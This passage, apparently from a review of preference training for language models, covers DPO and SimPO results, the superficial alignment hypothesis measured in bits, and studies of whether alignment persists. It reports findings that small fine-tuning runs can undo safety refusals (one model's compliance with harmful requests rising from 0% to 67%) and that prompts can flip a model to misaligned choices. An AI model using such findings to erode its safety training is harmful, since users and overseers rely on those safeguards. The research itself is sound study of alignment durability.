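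Lyu and colleagues tested the central assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions and then levelled off, at values they describe as around 0.5. They regard this as high for open-ended language and as support for a softer version of the assumption. But at an average probability of 0.5, the average rate 1 − p is also 0.5, so late tokens would still get about half the push of a completely unexpected token, far more than the near-zero gradients in the theorem imply.

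*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different reason for weaker gradients at late positions. An early token is part of the context for every later prediction, so the parameters that affect it receive signals from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own. On this account, any training on sequences produces the weakness, whatever the answers contain. The recovery examples of Qi and colleagues fit the predictability explanation better. Training on them uses the usual loss, but an unexpected refusal follows a harmful opening, so the model has to learn something new there, and the change then reaches further into the answer.

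The derivation assumes that training starts from a base model and that the answers follow a predictable script. Preference training of an instruct model can violate both conditions. If the model already refuses reliably, it predicts even the first word of a refusal. By the same reasoning, it then has little to learn from any token of the chosen answer, and training at first acts mostly on the unexpected opening of the rejected one. When the pairs are about contested questions, such as assisted dying, the argument can change direction in any sentence. Many later tokens therefore remain hard to predict, and the proof does not rule out DPO changing them.

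## How much information tuning adds, and how easily further training undoes it

If tuning mostly selects among things a model learned in pretraining, a short description should be enough to specify the selection. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues apply this idea by measuring, in bits, how much more information a pretrained model needs to do a task well. Other researchers start from the related idea that a superficial change should be easy to undo, and train tuned models further to see which changes remain.

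### Task complexity

A task T consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. In school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The complexity of the task at performance level δ is the length of the shortest program P whose average score is at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solves 90% of word problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it has to handle English as well as arithmetic. The conditional version lets the program use a model's weights θ without counting them towards its length:

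C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, meaning that some program of at most b bits gets the model to a score of δ. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that a pretrained model can reach a high δ with a small b on many tasks that would be complex without the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to define "high" and "small", so they report the best score they could reach at each program length.

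No algorithm can compute C exactly, but any program that works gives an upper bound. The programs here are Python scripts together with whatever data they need, and standard software libraries count as free. Earlier arguments for the hypothesis pointed out that adapting a model takes few examples, few changed parameters or just a good prompt. Each of these is a way to write a short program:

- **Examples.** The program contains compressed training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions.
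- **Parameters.** The program contains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and attaches it to the model.
- **Prompt.** The program contains a compressed prompt and places it before each question.

The model itself compresses the text. A token it gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so text it already predicts well takes almost no bits.

### How short the programs are

The experiments used three open models (SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B) at the end of their first pretraining stage. The tasks were school mathematics, English-to-French translation, and following checkable instructions such as "use only lowercase".

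With no adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. The script itself must account for most of those bits, since it takes about 2,800 bits for the example method and 3,700 for the prompt method. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones hardly improved on that. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. Instruction following needed longer programs, and all three models reached their best scores at slightly over 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes). Prompts worked best at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths and adapters at the longest.

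Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared random, pretrained and post-trained weights for the two smaller models. No program got a randomly initialized Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% in mathematics. The pretrained version could reach 67.6%, but needed a program of about 5 million bits. Pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best score of 58.4% only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a complete new set of weights. After post-training, SmolLM3 could reach 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to either model's score. Post-training thus greatly shortened the programs needed to reach the good scores that pretraining had made possible. Both models had seen training data for these two tasks during post-training, which may explain part of the drop in program length.

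This drop shows that little remained to be specified after post-training, but it doesn't show that post-training added little information. C(T_δ | θ) treats the weights as given, so it doesn't count anything that post-training wrote into them, and SmolLM3's post-training used about 150 gigabytes of text.

### The objection that performance keeps rising

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argued that if tuning only selected a format, a few examples should be enough to gain its full benefit. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on growing sets of examples. Accuracy P rose as a power law in the number of examples D, P ∝ D^(1/c), with the constant c fitted to each model and task. In mathematics and multi-step question answering, formatting errors had largely levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning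 errors kept falling.

Another comparison used two copies of Llama-3-8B, one trained on the 1,000 LIMA demonstrations and the other on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. GPT-4o nevertheless preferred the LIMA copy's answers in 84.4% of cases. Researchers who rely on such preferences can therefore mistake a better style for a better answer.

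Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the performance level δ belongs in the definition. A model can need very little information to reach 70% on a task and a great deal to reach 95%, so rising scores do not contradict the hypothesis. Their mathematics training set of 395,000 examples compresses to under 4 megabytes, and by that standard the 7,500 mathematics problems that Raghavendra and colleagues used would also make a short program. This answers the objection, but it makes the hypothesis a matter of degree. Both groups describe scores that rise quickly and then slowly, and they disagree about which part of the rise to call "superficial".

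### What this implies for a further preference stage

An aligned checkpoint's weights θ already include the developer's post-training. Further preference training therefore has little left to specify on tasks like those in the study, and a short prompt might match much of what it could gain. This is an inference, since the study measured post-training as a whole and didn't isolate a preference stage. It also didn't test values.

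The framework could include such a test by scoring a model's advice 1 when it puts honesty above kindness and 0 otherwise. An aligned model would probably need only a one-sentence prompt to score well, but the same would be true of a task that rewards the opposite. Low complexity would therefore not show whether the model puts honesty or kindness first by default.

### Why a short description can have large effects

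The amount of information in a change is a poor measure of its importance. Suppose a program advises engineers who discover a safety defect that their employer wants to hide, and it recommends disclosure whenever public safety conflicts with the employer's interests. A one-bit switch that exchanges "disclose" and "stay silent" would reverse its advice in every such conflict. Adding a guide to punctuation and headings could take thousands of bits and leave the advice unchanged.

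Swapping the chosen and rejected answers throughout a DPO dataset makes the same training run push the model the opposite way, and it adds only one bit to the program that describes the run. Even the original judgements contain little information. Given a prompt and both answers, each label takes at most one bit, because it only records which answer won. A dataset of 60,000 pairs therefore holds at most 60,000 bits of judgement, or 7.5 kilobytes, which is enough to specify a great many standards.

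A prompt of a few dozen words can reverse nearly all of a released model's choices. In a check reported in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. The model chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when a one-sentence prompt described a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99% of the time when the prompt asked what a misaligned AI would choose. It was following instructions in both cases, so this is not evidence that its values changed.

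Training can be similarly sensitive to the standard it rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replaced 5% of a reinforcement learning mixture with conversations that called for traits such as honesty and caution. Rewarding those traits significantly improved results on 7 of 10 representative evaluations outside the training data, while rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations significantly improved none. Only the standard for judging the answers differed, though that difference amounts to much more than one bit because the reward criteria were specific to each conversation.

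### The claim that models spring back

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) examine whether tuning is superficial by considering whether its effects persist. They argue that language models are "elastic", meaning that further training tends to return a tuned model to its pretrained behaviour. The paper won a Best Paper award in 2025 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference.

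Their argument uses the same link between prediction and compression. A model trained on several datasets is in effect compressing them together, and with limited capacity it does best overall by favouring the largest. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a still smaller set used for later fine-tuning. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂. As D₃ grows, both get worse, at rates related by:

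dγ₂/dl = Θ( k · dγ₁/dl ),  where l = |D₃|/|D₂| and k = |D₁|/|D₂|

Θ means "equal up to a constant factor", so with 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data deteriorates on the order of 1,000 times faster than its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

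The theorem assumes a particular probability distribution over possible answers and treats all three datasets as training data for a single model. In practice, fine-tuning happens after pretraining and usually doesn't include the pretraining text, so the theorem is more a reason to run the experiments than a prediction of their results.

To test whether models resist alignment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models in three steps and saved a checkpoint after each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on text from later ones, and later checkpoints on text from earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' text gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721). This may show resistance to alignment, but it could also mean that earlier checkpoints write more predictable text.

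The main experiment tested what the paper calls rebound. Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than those trained on fewer. The decline levelled off after the initial drop, which the paper interprets as the models nearing their pretrained behaviour. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial drop was faster in larger models. It was also faster in versions of TinyLlama that had seen more pretraining text, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

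These results come from base models and SFT, and the second stage trained directly against the first, which could erase almost any behaviour. Rebound also doesn't distinguish values from style, since the same pattern appeared when the first stage taught models to continue film reviews in a positive tone and the second taught them to use a negative one.

### Replications and challenges

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reproduced the rebound in newer base models, again with SFT. It also occurred in the other direction, as models trained to give misaligned answers quickly recovered when fine-tuned on benign data. Models that had learned refusals from a fixed template lost them faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the later data had nothing to do with safety. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*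 (2026), the fine-tuning examples that clash most with an aligned model's predictions contribute most to the reversion.

Huang and colleagues also trained models towards a behaviour, reversed it until the scores matched the starting level, and then repeated the original training. The longer the first round had been, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. If elasticity were the only cause, models with equal scores should respond alike to the repeated training. The first round evidently left a change in the weights that the behavioural score did not measure.

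Two results for models trained with DPO differ on how easily further training undoes alignment. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a Llama 3.1 base model aligned with DPO on safety data complied with none of the harmful test requests. It complied with 67.0% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instruction examples, and with 67.9% after 5,000. Tice and colleagues took models with 6.9 billion parameters through SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs, then trained them on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rates at which these models chose misaligned actions changed little during this further training, and Tice and colleagues reported no evidence of elasticity.

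The experiments differ in too many ways to show why one model was fragile and the others were stable. The fragile model had been through DPO on safety data alone, and its later training examples taught it to comply with whatever the user asked. The stable models had much broader post-training, and their later training on questions about code had little to do with choosing between two courses of action. The experiments also measured different behaviours, refusing requests for the fragile model and picking between options for the stable ones. The results do show that further training does not always return a model to its pretrained state.

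Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) report in *Alignment Inertia* that the behaviour of released aligned models is hard to change by either prompting or fine-tuning. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to keep or remove posts, then imposed a stricter or looser policy and counted how many of the decisions that conflicted with it changed. When a prompt told Llama to be stricter about medical claims, only 10.2% of its decisions to keep a claim changed. Fine-tuning on the new policy raised this to 45.2%, but in six of the eight conditions fine-tuning changed fewer decisions than prompting did.

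The measure of resistance seems to overstate it. When the policy is stricter, the measure counts as a conflict every post that the model first kept, including posts that the policy would also keep. In the hate-speech test, 99 of the 127 posts counted as conflicts for Llama were labelled neither hateful nor offensive. The fine-tuned model removed only 5 of those 99 but 22 of the other 28, which looks more like following the policy than resisting it.

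The clearest evidence of durable change comes from reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice, one from after their training on beneficial traits and one from before it. Both became worse at medicine, dropping 0.31 and 0.35 on a health benchmark scored from 0 to 1. On a general misalignment test, the later model dropped 0.08 and the earlier model 0.36. This is evidence against the claim that more deeply aligned models revert faster. But the earlier model had not yet received any reinforcement learning, so the durability may come from extensive reinforcement learning in general rather than from the traits it rewarded.

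## What further preference training does to released instruct models on benchmarks

The most direct way to study preference training of an aligned model is to take a company's released instruct model, train it further with DPO or a similar method, and compare its benchmark scores before and after. Many published comparisons follow the set-up of the 2024 SimPO paper. In these experiments, the trained model's answers win far more often when another language model judges them, but its knowledge scores change very little.

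### The Base and Instruct settings

The Base setting starts from an SFT-only model and trains it on about 61,000 ready-made pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by various models. The Instruct setting starts from a released model and uses only UltraFeedback's prompts. The model writes its own answers, and a scoring model called PairRM picks the pairs from them.

In the Instruct setting, the model could therefore already write the chosen answers. Training makes it more often write the kind of answer that the scoring model rates highly, so the choice of scoring model matters. When Meng and colleagues replaced the scoring model, PairRM, with a stronger one, the results improved significantly.

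The main measure is AlpacaEval 2. The trained model and GPT-4 Turbo each answer 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo also judges which answer is better. The raw win rate is the trained model's share of wins. Because judges tend to favour longer answers, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, used the same four settings to test RMiPO, a variant of SimPO that adjusts the margin γ for each pair. They reported these length-controlled win rates:

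| Starting model | Before training | DPO | SimPO | RMiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Base | 8.4% | 15.1% | 21.5% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, Base | 6.2% | 18.2% | 22.0% | 25.2% |
| Mistral-7B, Instruct | 17.1% | 26.8% | 32.1% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, Instruct | 26.0% | 40.3% | 44.7% | 49.1% |

With DPO, the two released models gained 9.7 and 14.3 points, compared with 6.7 and 12.0 for the corresponding SFT-only models. The developers' tuning had evidently left room for improvement on this benchmark. The released models were trained on different preference pairs from the SFT-only models, so their larger gains don't show that aligned models respond more strongly to preference training.

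The starting, DPO and SimPO scores match those of Meng and colleagues to the last digit, so Liao and colleagues probably copied them. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) ran their own experiments on the same released models. DPO raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 33.4% to 44.2% and that of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 27.7% to 36.6%. These gains are similar to those in the table, but the starting scores are 7 to 11 points higher, so such scores are comparable only within a study. They also ran DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in three rounds, each on a different part of the prompts. The win rate rose to 40.0%, then 42.2%, then 42.4%, so most of the benefit came from the first round.

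Llama-3-8B-Instruct made no such gain on MT-Bench, another judged benchmark. GPT-4 grades each answer separately from 1 to 10, and the model averaged 8.1 before DPO and 8.0 after. The SFT-only Llama model rose from 6.6 to 7.7. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and the instruct model may already have been close to the highest grades this judge gives. Even so, the instruct model's improvement seems easier to detect when the judge compares two answers directly.

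### How length and tone affect a judge

Controlling for answer length can change which method looks better. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, CPO had a higher raw win rate than DPO (28.8% against 24.9%) but a lower length-controlled win rate (23.8% against 26.8%). Meng and colleagues found that CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's. Longer answers cannot explain Llama-3-8B-Instruct's gain, however, because DPO made its answers about 3% shorter.

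In an example from Rashidinejad and Tian, DPO made a model's answer longer without changing its conclusion. The model had to say how many horses appear in a riddle about two racehorses named One One and Two Two. After SFT alone, it answered "two" in a 12-word sentence. After DPO, it gave the same answer in 61 words, restating the riddle and adding up the horses at the end.

Length control does not adjust for headings, bold type or tone. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tested how much features like these influence a judge. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of an older GPT-4 model. They also asked the judge for a preference on each of five criteria. Averaged over four judge models, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness,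 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

The near-perfect correlation with style does not prove that style determines the verdict. A judge that prefers an answer overall may rate it higher on every criterion, and models that write well may also make fewer mistakes.

A second experiment is more informative because Feuer and colleagues altered the answers themselves. They took the answers of their top-scoring model and changed them in one respect at a time:

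- **Repetitive wording**, without synonyms or unusual words, reduced the score by 8%.
- **A factual error**, made by changing one important fact in each answer, reduced it by 13%.
- **Extreme compression** reduced it by 63%.
- **A sarcastic, irritating tone** reduced it by 96%.

These changes differ in size. One wrong fact leaves most of a long answer intact, whereas sarcasm affects every sentence and would put off many human readers too. Compression can also remove explanation a reader needs. But if an error in every answer lowers the score by only 13%, a high win rate is poor evidence of accuracy.

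Feuer and colleagues then ran DPO with UltraFeedback on three SFT-only versions of Llama-3-8B, each fine-tuned on a different dataset. They compared the judge's score with results on 19 benchmarks that have known correct answers, grouped into three areas.

| SFT dataset | Judge's score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
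| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

In every case, the score given by the judge rose while the knowledge score fell slightly. The Magpie model's score from the judge more than doubled, but its instruction-following score rose by only 1.9 points, less than the margin of error.

Human votes provide some evidence that the gains are not limited to automated judges. SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Google's Gemma-2-9B-it from 51.1% to 72.4%. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the model moved from 36th to 25th place. But the voters, like automated judges, may have responded to style, and the new answers were 17% longer on AlpacaEval 2.

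### Knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness

Tests with fixed answers are less exposed to these effects. Meng and colleagues reported results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, DPO changed all three scores by less than 0.2 points, even though the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose by more than half. Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed more, and the two studies disagree about its mathematics:

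| Study | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Before training | 67.1 | 68.7 | 51.7 |
| Meng and colleagues | DPO | 66.9 | 49.8 | 59.0 |
| Meng and colleagues | DPO with a length penalty | 66.7 | 43.9 | 60.3 |
| Meng and colleagues | SimPO | 65.6 | 50.7 | 60.7 |
| Rashidinejad and Tian | Before training | 65.7 | 75.3 | 51.7 |
| Rashidinejad and Tian | DPO with a length penalty | 65.7 | 75.8 | 58.9 |
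| Rashidinejad and Tian | SimPO | 65.8 | 72.4 | 57.4 |

The table omits Rashidinejad and Tian's scores for ordinary DPO in this set-up because they are identical on all eight tasks to those printed for another method and dataset, which suggests a copying error. When Rashidinejad and Tian ran DPO on a different set of prompts, the GSM8K score rose from 75.3 to 76.4.

Preference training therefore does not always cause the large drop in mathematics scores. Meng and colleagues suggested several possible causes, including the training data, the training settings and a mismatch in the chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's). A template mismatch would mean that the model had become more sensitive to the test's format, not that it had lost the ability to do arithmetic. They also noted that DPO may fail to make the chosen answers more likely, which is especially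 harmful when a correct and an incorrect solution differ by a single token.

Training on UltraFeedback can even improve mathematics scores. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used it for DPO on an SFT-only version of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's score rose from 76.2 to 78.5 on GSM8K and from 12.1 to 18.8 on MATH, a harder test, but by only 0.2 points on MMLU. An SFT-only Qwen model also improved on both mathematics tests.

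Answers that a judge prefers can also follow explicit instructions less well. On IFEval, which checks requirements such as a minimum number of words, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score fell from 54.4 to 50.7 after DPO with a length penalty in Rashidinejad and Tian's experiments. After SimPO, it was almost unchanged at 54.1.

### Learning from the difference between weak answers

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that preference training can improve ability. They propose that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, the "delta", even if it could already write a better answer than either.

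One of their tests used a purely stylistic feature, the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally averaged 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings moved this average towards three, to 4.4. DPO on pairs that favoured three headings over two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. DPO had therefore taught the model the direction of the difference within each pair rather than the number of headings in the chosen answers.

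The hypothesis came from an earlier experiment on the general quality of answers. Geng and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback answer written by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining pairs. Its average over eight benchmarks was 63.9 before training, 56.1 after SFT on the chosen answers, and 64.5 after DPO on the same pairs. Without AlpacaEval 2, one of the eight benchmarks, the gain from DPO is still about half a point.

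In another run, the chosen answers were the model's own and the rejected ones came from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 64.3, while training on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. The effects are small, but their opposite signs suggest that it mattered which answers were preferred.

The gains were much larger for Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model tuned only on demonstrations. The chosen answers came from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, which had about the same average ability as the Tülu model, and the rejected ones came from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. DPO raised the average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The Tülu developers had reached 63.0 using answers from much stronger models and ratings from GPT-4o. GSM8K rose from 76.0 to 83.4 and MATH from 31.2 to 42.6, so the improvement went well beyond style.

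A simple classifier shows why two weak teachers can help a stronger student. Suppose a model with parameters θ assigns label 1 to an input x with probability σ(⟨θ,x⟩), where ⟨θ,x⟩ is the dot product. Let θ∗ be the parameters of a perfect classifier. A model's quality α is the cosine of the angle between its parameters and θ∗. The student has quality α₀, and the teachers that supply the chosen and rejected labels, y_c and y_r, have qualities α_c and α_r, with α_c > α_r. Both teachers may be worse than the student.

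Training raises log p(y_c|x) − log p(y_r|x). The gradient of log p(y|x) is (y − σ(⟨θ,x⟩))·x, so the student's own prediction cancels in the subtraction:

gradient = (y_c − y_r) · x

The student learns only from inputs on which the teachers disagree. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the average gradient points along the difference between the teachers' directions:

v = θ_c/|θ_c| − θ_r/|θ_r|,  with ⟨v, θ∗⟩ = α_c − α_r > 0

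The component along θ∗ is positive however weak the teachers are, because it depends only on the gap between them. A step along v also passes on some of their errors. Let e₀ and e_v be the parts of the student's direction and of v that are perpendicular to θ∗. A small step improves the student if:

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ · ⟨e₀, e_v⟩ > 0

With many parameters, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so the last term is usually small. Training still has to stop before the teachers' errors build up.

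The same two teachers help a better student less, because the factor 1 − α₀² falls from 0.75 at α₀ = 0.5 to 0.19 at α₀ = 0.9. This matches the released instruct model's smaller gains, but the result is for linear classifiers, and the experiments on the two language models used different data.

Training a model to prefer better answers does not always improve it. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models. Its benchmark scores improved as the quality gap between the paired answers grew to about 0.55 points, as rated by GPT-4o on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training Tülu to prefer the largest model's answers to those of either of the two next largest made it worse. The preferred and rejected answers were both much better than Tülu's own, and DPO made both less likely, so the training may have suppressed good behaviour.

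Developers have since used the method in new models, such as AMD's Instella-MoE, which went through DPO with delta learning after SFT (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026, *Instella-MoE Technical Report*). The model sends each token to 6 of 64 specialized subnetworks, called experts. During DPO, the developers turned off the mechanisms that balance the load between experts, to limit changes in which experts handle which tokens. Preference training can therefore affect how a model processes text in ways the preference labels don't specify.

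The bold-heading experiment and the classifier don't depend on what kind of difference the pairs contain. If the chosen answers consistently favour honesty over kindness slightly more than the rejected ones do, the same mechanism could in principle make a model more honest than any answer in the data, though Geng and colleagues did not test this.

### Benchmarks that come close to values

Some of these apparent tests of values mostly measure other things, such as knowledge. Feuer and colleagues count a model as more honest if it scores higher on world knowledge, since a model cannot reliably state facts it hasn't learned. But a model that has learned a fact can still mislead a user who would rather hear something else. A higher score on TruthfulQA could reflect better knowledge of common misconceptions, greater caution or a stronger priority on accuracy. Meng and colleagues suggest that the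 preference data may include examples that stress truthfulness, though they describe UltraFeedback as mainly about helpfulness.

Safety tests come closer to measuring values, since refusing a request is a decision. Feuer and colleagues found that DPO raised the Magpie model's safety score by 5.0 points, but raised the other two models' scores by less than one point. Liao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Anthropic's public preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method reached an average win rate of 64.8%, compared with 61.8% for DPO. Without a score for the model before this training, these figures compare the two methods but do not show how much either one changed the model's behaviour.

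AlpacaEval 2 and MMLU do not measure which side a model takes on a contested question or which of two conflicting values it favours. If DPO led Llama-3-8B-Instruct to advise loyalty to a friend where it used to advise honesty, its AlpacaEval 2 win rate would change only if the judge preferred one kind of advice, and its MMLU score might not change. Neither stable benchmark scores nor a higher win rate is therefore evidence of whether a model's values changed.

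## What the training pairs teach when style and substance coincide

In Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings, the answers in each pair differed in a known way, and DPO taught the model the direction of that difference. In ordinary preference data, a chosen answer may be longer, better formatted, more accurate and more cautious than the rejected one, and the label doesn't record which of these differences decided the choice. A model trained with DPO can learn from all of them. What it learns about values therefore depends on how often the two answers differ in values and on what else differs at the same time.

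### Why DPO learns every average difference

For each pair, the DPO loss is −log σ(βΔ), where the margin Δ is the change since training began in the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities:

Δ = log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_θ(y_l|x) ) − log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

At the start of training every margin is zero and σ(0) = 1/2, so the gradient is a plain average over the pairs:

∇L = −(β/2) · E[ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

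If a feature is stronger in the chosen answer for half the pairs and stronger by the same amount in the rejected answer for the other half, the differences cancel in this average. Differences that are mostly in one direction remain, whether or not they influenced the raters.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analysed this in a simplified model. Each answer has a list of numerical features, such as accuracy and length, and the model's log-probability for the answer is linear in these features, with weights θ. Causal features determine how good an answer is, while spurious ones are only correlated with the raters' choices in the training data. If μ is the average feature difference between chosen and rejected answers, the first gradient of the loss is −(β/2)·μ. Training steps against the gradient, so when chosen answers are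 longer on average, the first step increases the weight on length.

Later steps can correct this. As long as the margins stay small, training settles where

Σ · (θ − θ_ref) = (2/β) · μ

Here Σ holds the average products of the feature differences. Suppose there are two features, accuracy and length, and score each difference +1 if it favours the chosen answer and −1 if it favours the rejected one. If ρ is the average product of the two scores, the weight on length changes by

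(2/β) · (μ_length − ρ · μ_accuracy) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the chosen answer is the more accurate one in 70% of pairs and the longer one in 60%, and the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 75%. Then μ_accuracy is 0.4, μ_length is 0.2 and ρ is 0.5, so the weight on length returns to its starting value. Longer answers win in these data only because they tend to be more accurate, and the pairs where the more accurate answer is shorter show this. If raters also like length for its own sake, so that the chosen answer is longer in 70% of pairs, training ends up adding as much weight to length as to accuracy.

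The first case depends on an exact cancellation, so Moya and colleagues conclude that spurious features generally keep some weight. Collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't help, because μ and Σ stay the same. If accuracy and length always coincide, ρ equals 1 and the equation has no unique solution, so the data cannot determine whether the model should follow accuracy or length.

Length was the best-known case before this general account. Earlier studies reviewed by Moya and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF or DPO favoured longer answers regardless of quality. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) describes two remedies from 2024. Park and colleagues added a length margin to the objective. Lu and colleagues addressed the fact that DPO sums over more terms for the longer answer. Their method, SamPO, computes the reward from the same number of tokens drawn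 from each answer. Both remedies correct for length but not for format, phrasing or tone.

### Separating facts from style

Yamamoto and Kawahara try to remove the influence of style as a whole. They assume that each pair's margin is roughly the sum of a factual part and a style part:

Δ_i ≈ Δ_i(fact) + Δ(style)

The style part has no index i because it is assumed to be the same for every pair. This is plausible for this dataset, in which every chosen answer is a reference answer in a fixed template and every rejected answer is the model's own. Many of the rejected answers are correct, so those pairs differ only in style.

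They illustrate the problem with five pairs. Two differ in fact and three only in style, and each pair pushes the model one unit in the style direction. The two factual pairs also push it one unit towards the right facts. Plain DPO adds everything up and ends at style 5 and fact 2. Dropping the style-only pairs would still leave 2 units of style, from the factual pairs. Yamamoto and Kawahara instead swap the chosen and rejected answers in the style-only pairs and give these pairs a weight of

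w = p / (1 − p)

where p is the share of pairs that differ in fact. Here p is 2/5 and w is 2/3, so the style part is 2 − 3 · (2/3) = 0 and the factual part remains 2.

They first trained released models on texts containing new facts, then tested the method on those models. One benchmark, AToKE, tests knowledge of both the old and the new fact when something changes over time, such as when a footballer moves from Manchester United to Arsenal. An AI judge sorted the training pairs by whether the rejected answer was factually wrong.

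| Model | Pairs differing only in style | Accuracy before DPO | Plain DPO | Style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 27% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

Plain DPO did the most damage where most pairs differed only in style. Lowering the probability of a rejected answer makes its content less likely as well as its wording, and here that content was usually correct. So pairs that differ only in style can change what a model asserts. These results come from one training run per model and method.

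The gains were smaller on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories that the model has to answer from memory. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 56.2% after learning the stories. No configuration of plain DPO got above 56.8%, even when Yamamoto and Kawahara dropped the style-only pairs. Correcting for length with SamPO raised this to 57.3%. The new method averaged 58.6% over three runs at each run's best checkpoint, but only 56.8% at the end of training. The 58.6% is somewhat optimistic because it comes from picking the best checkpoint by its test score.

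### Where the split fails

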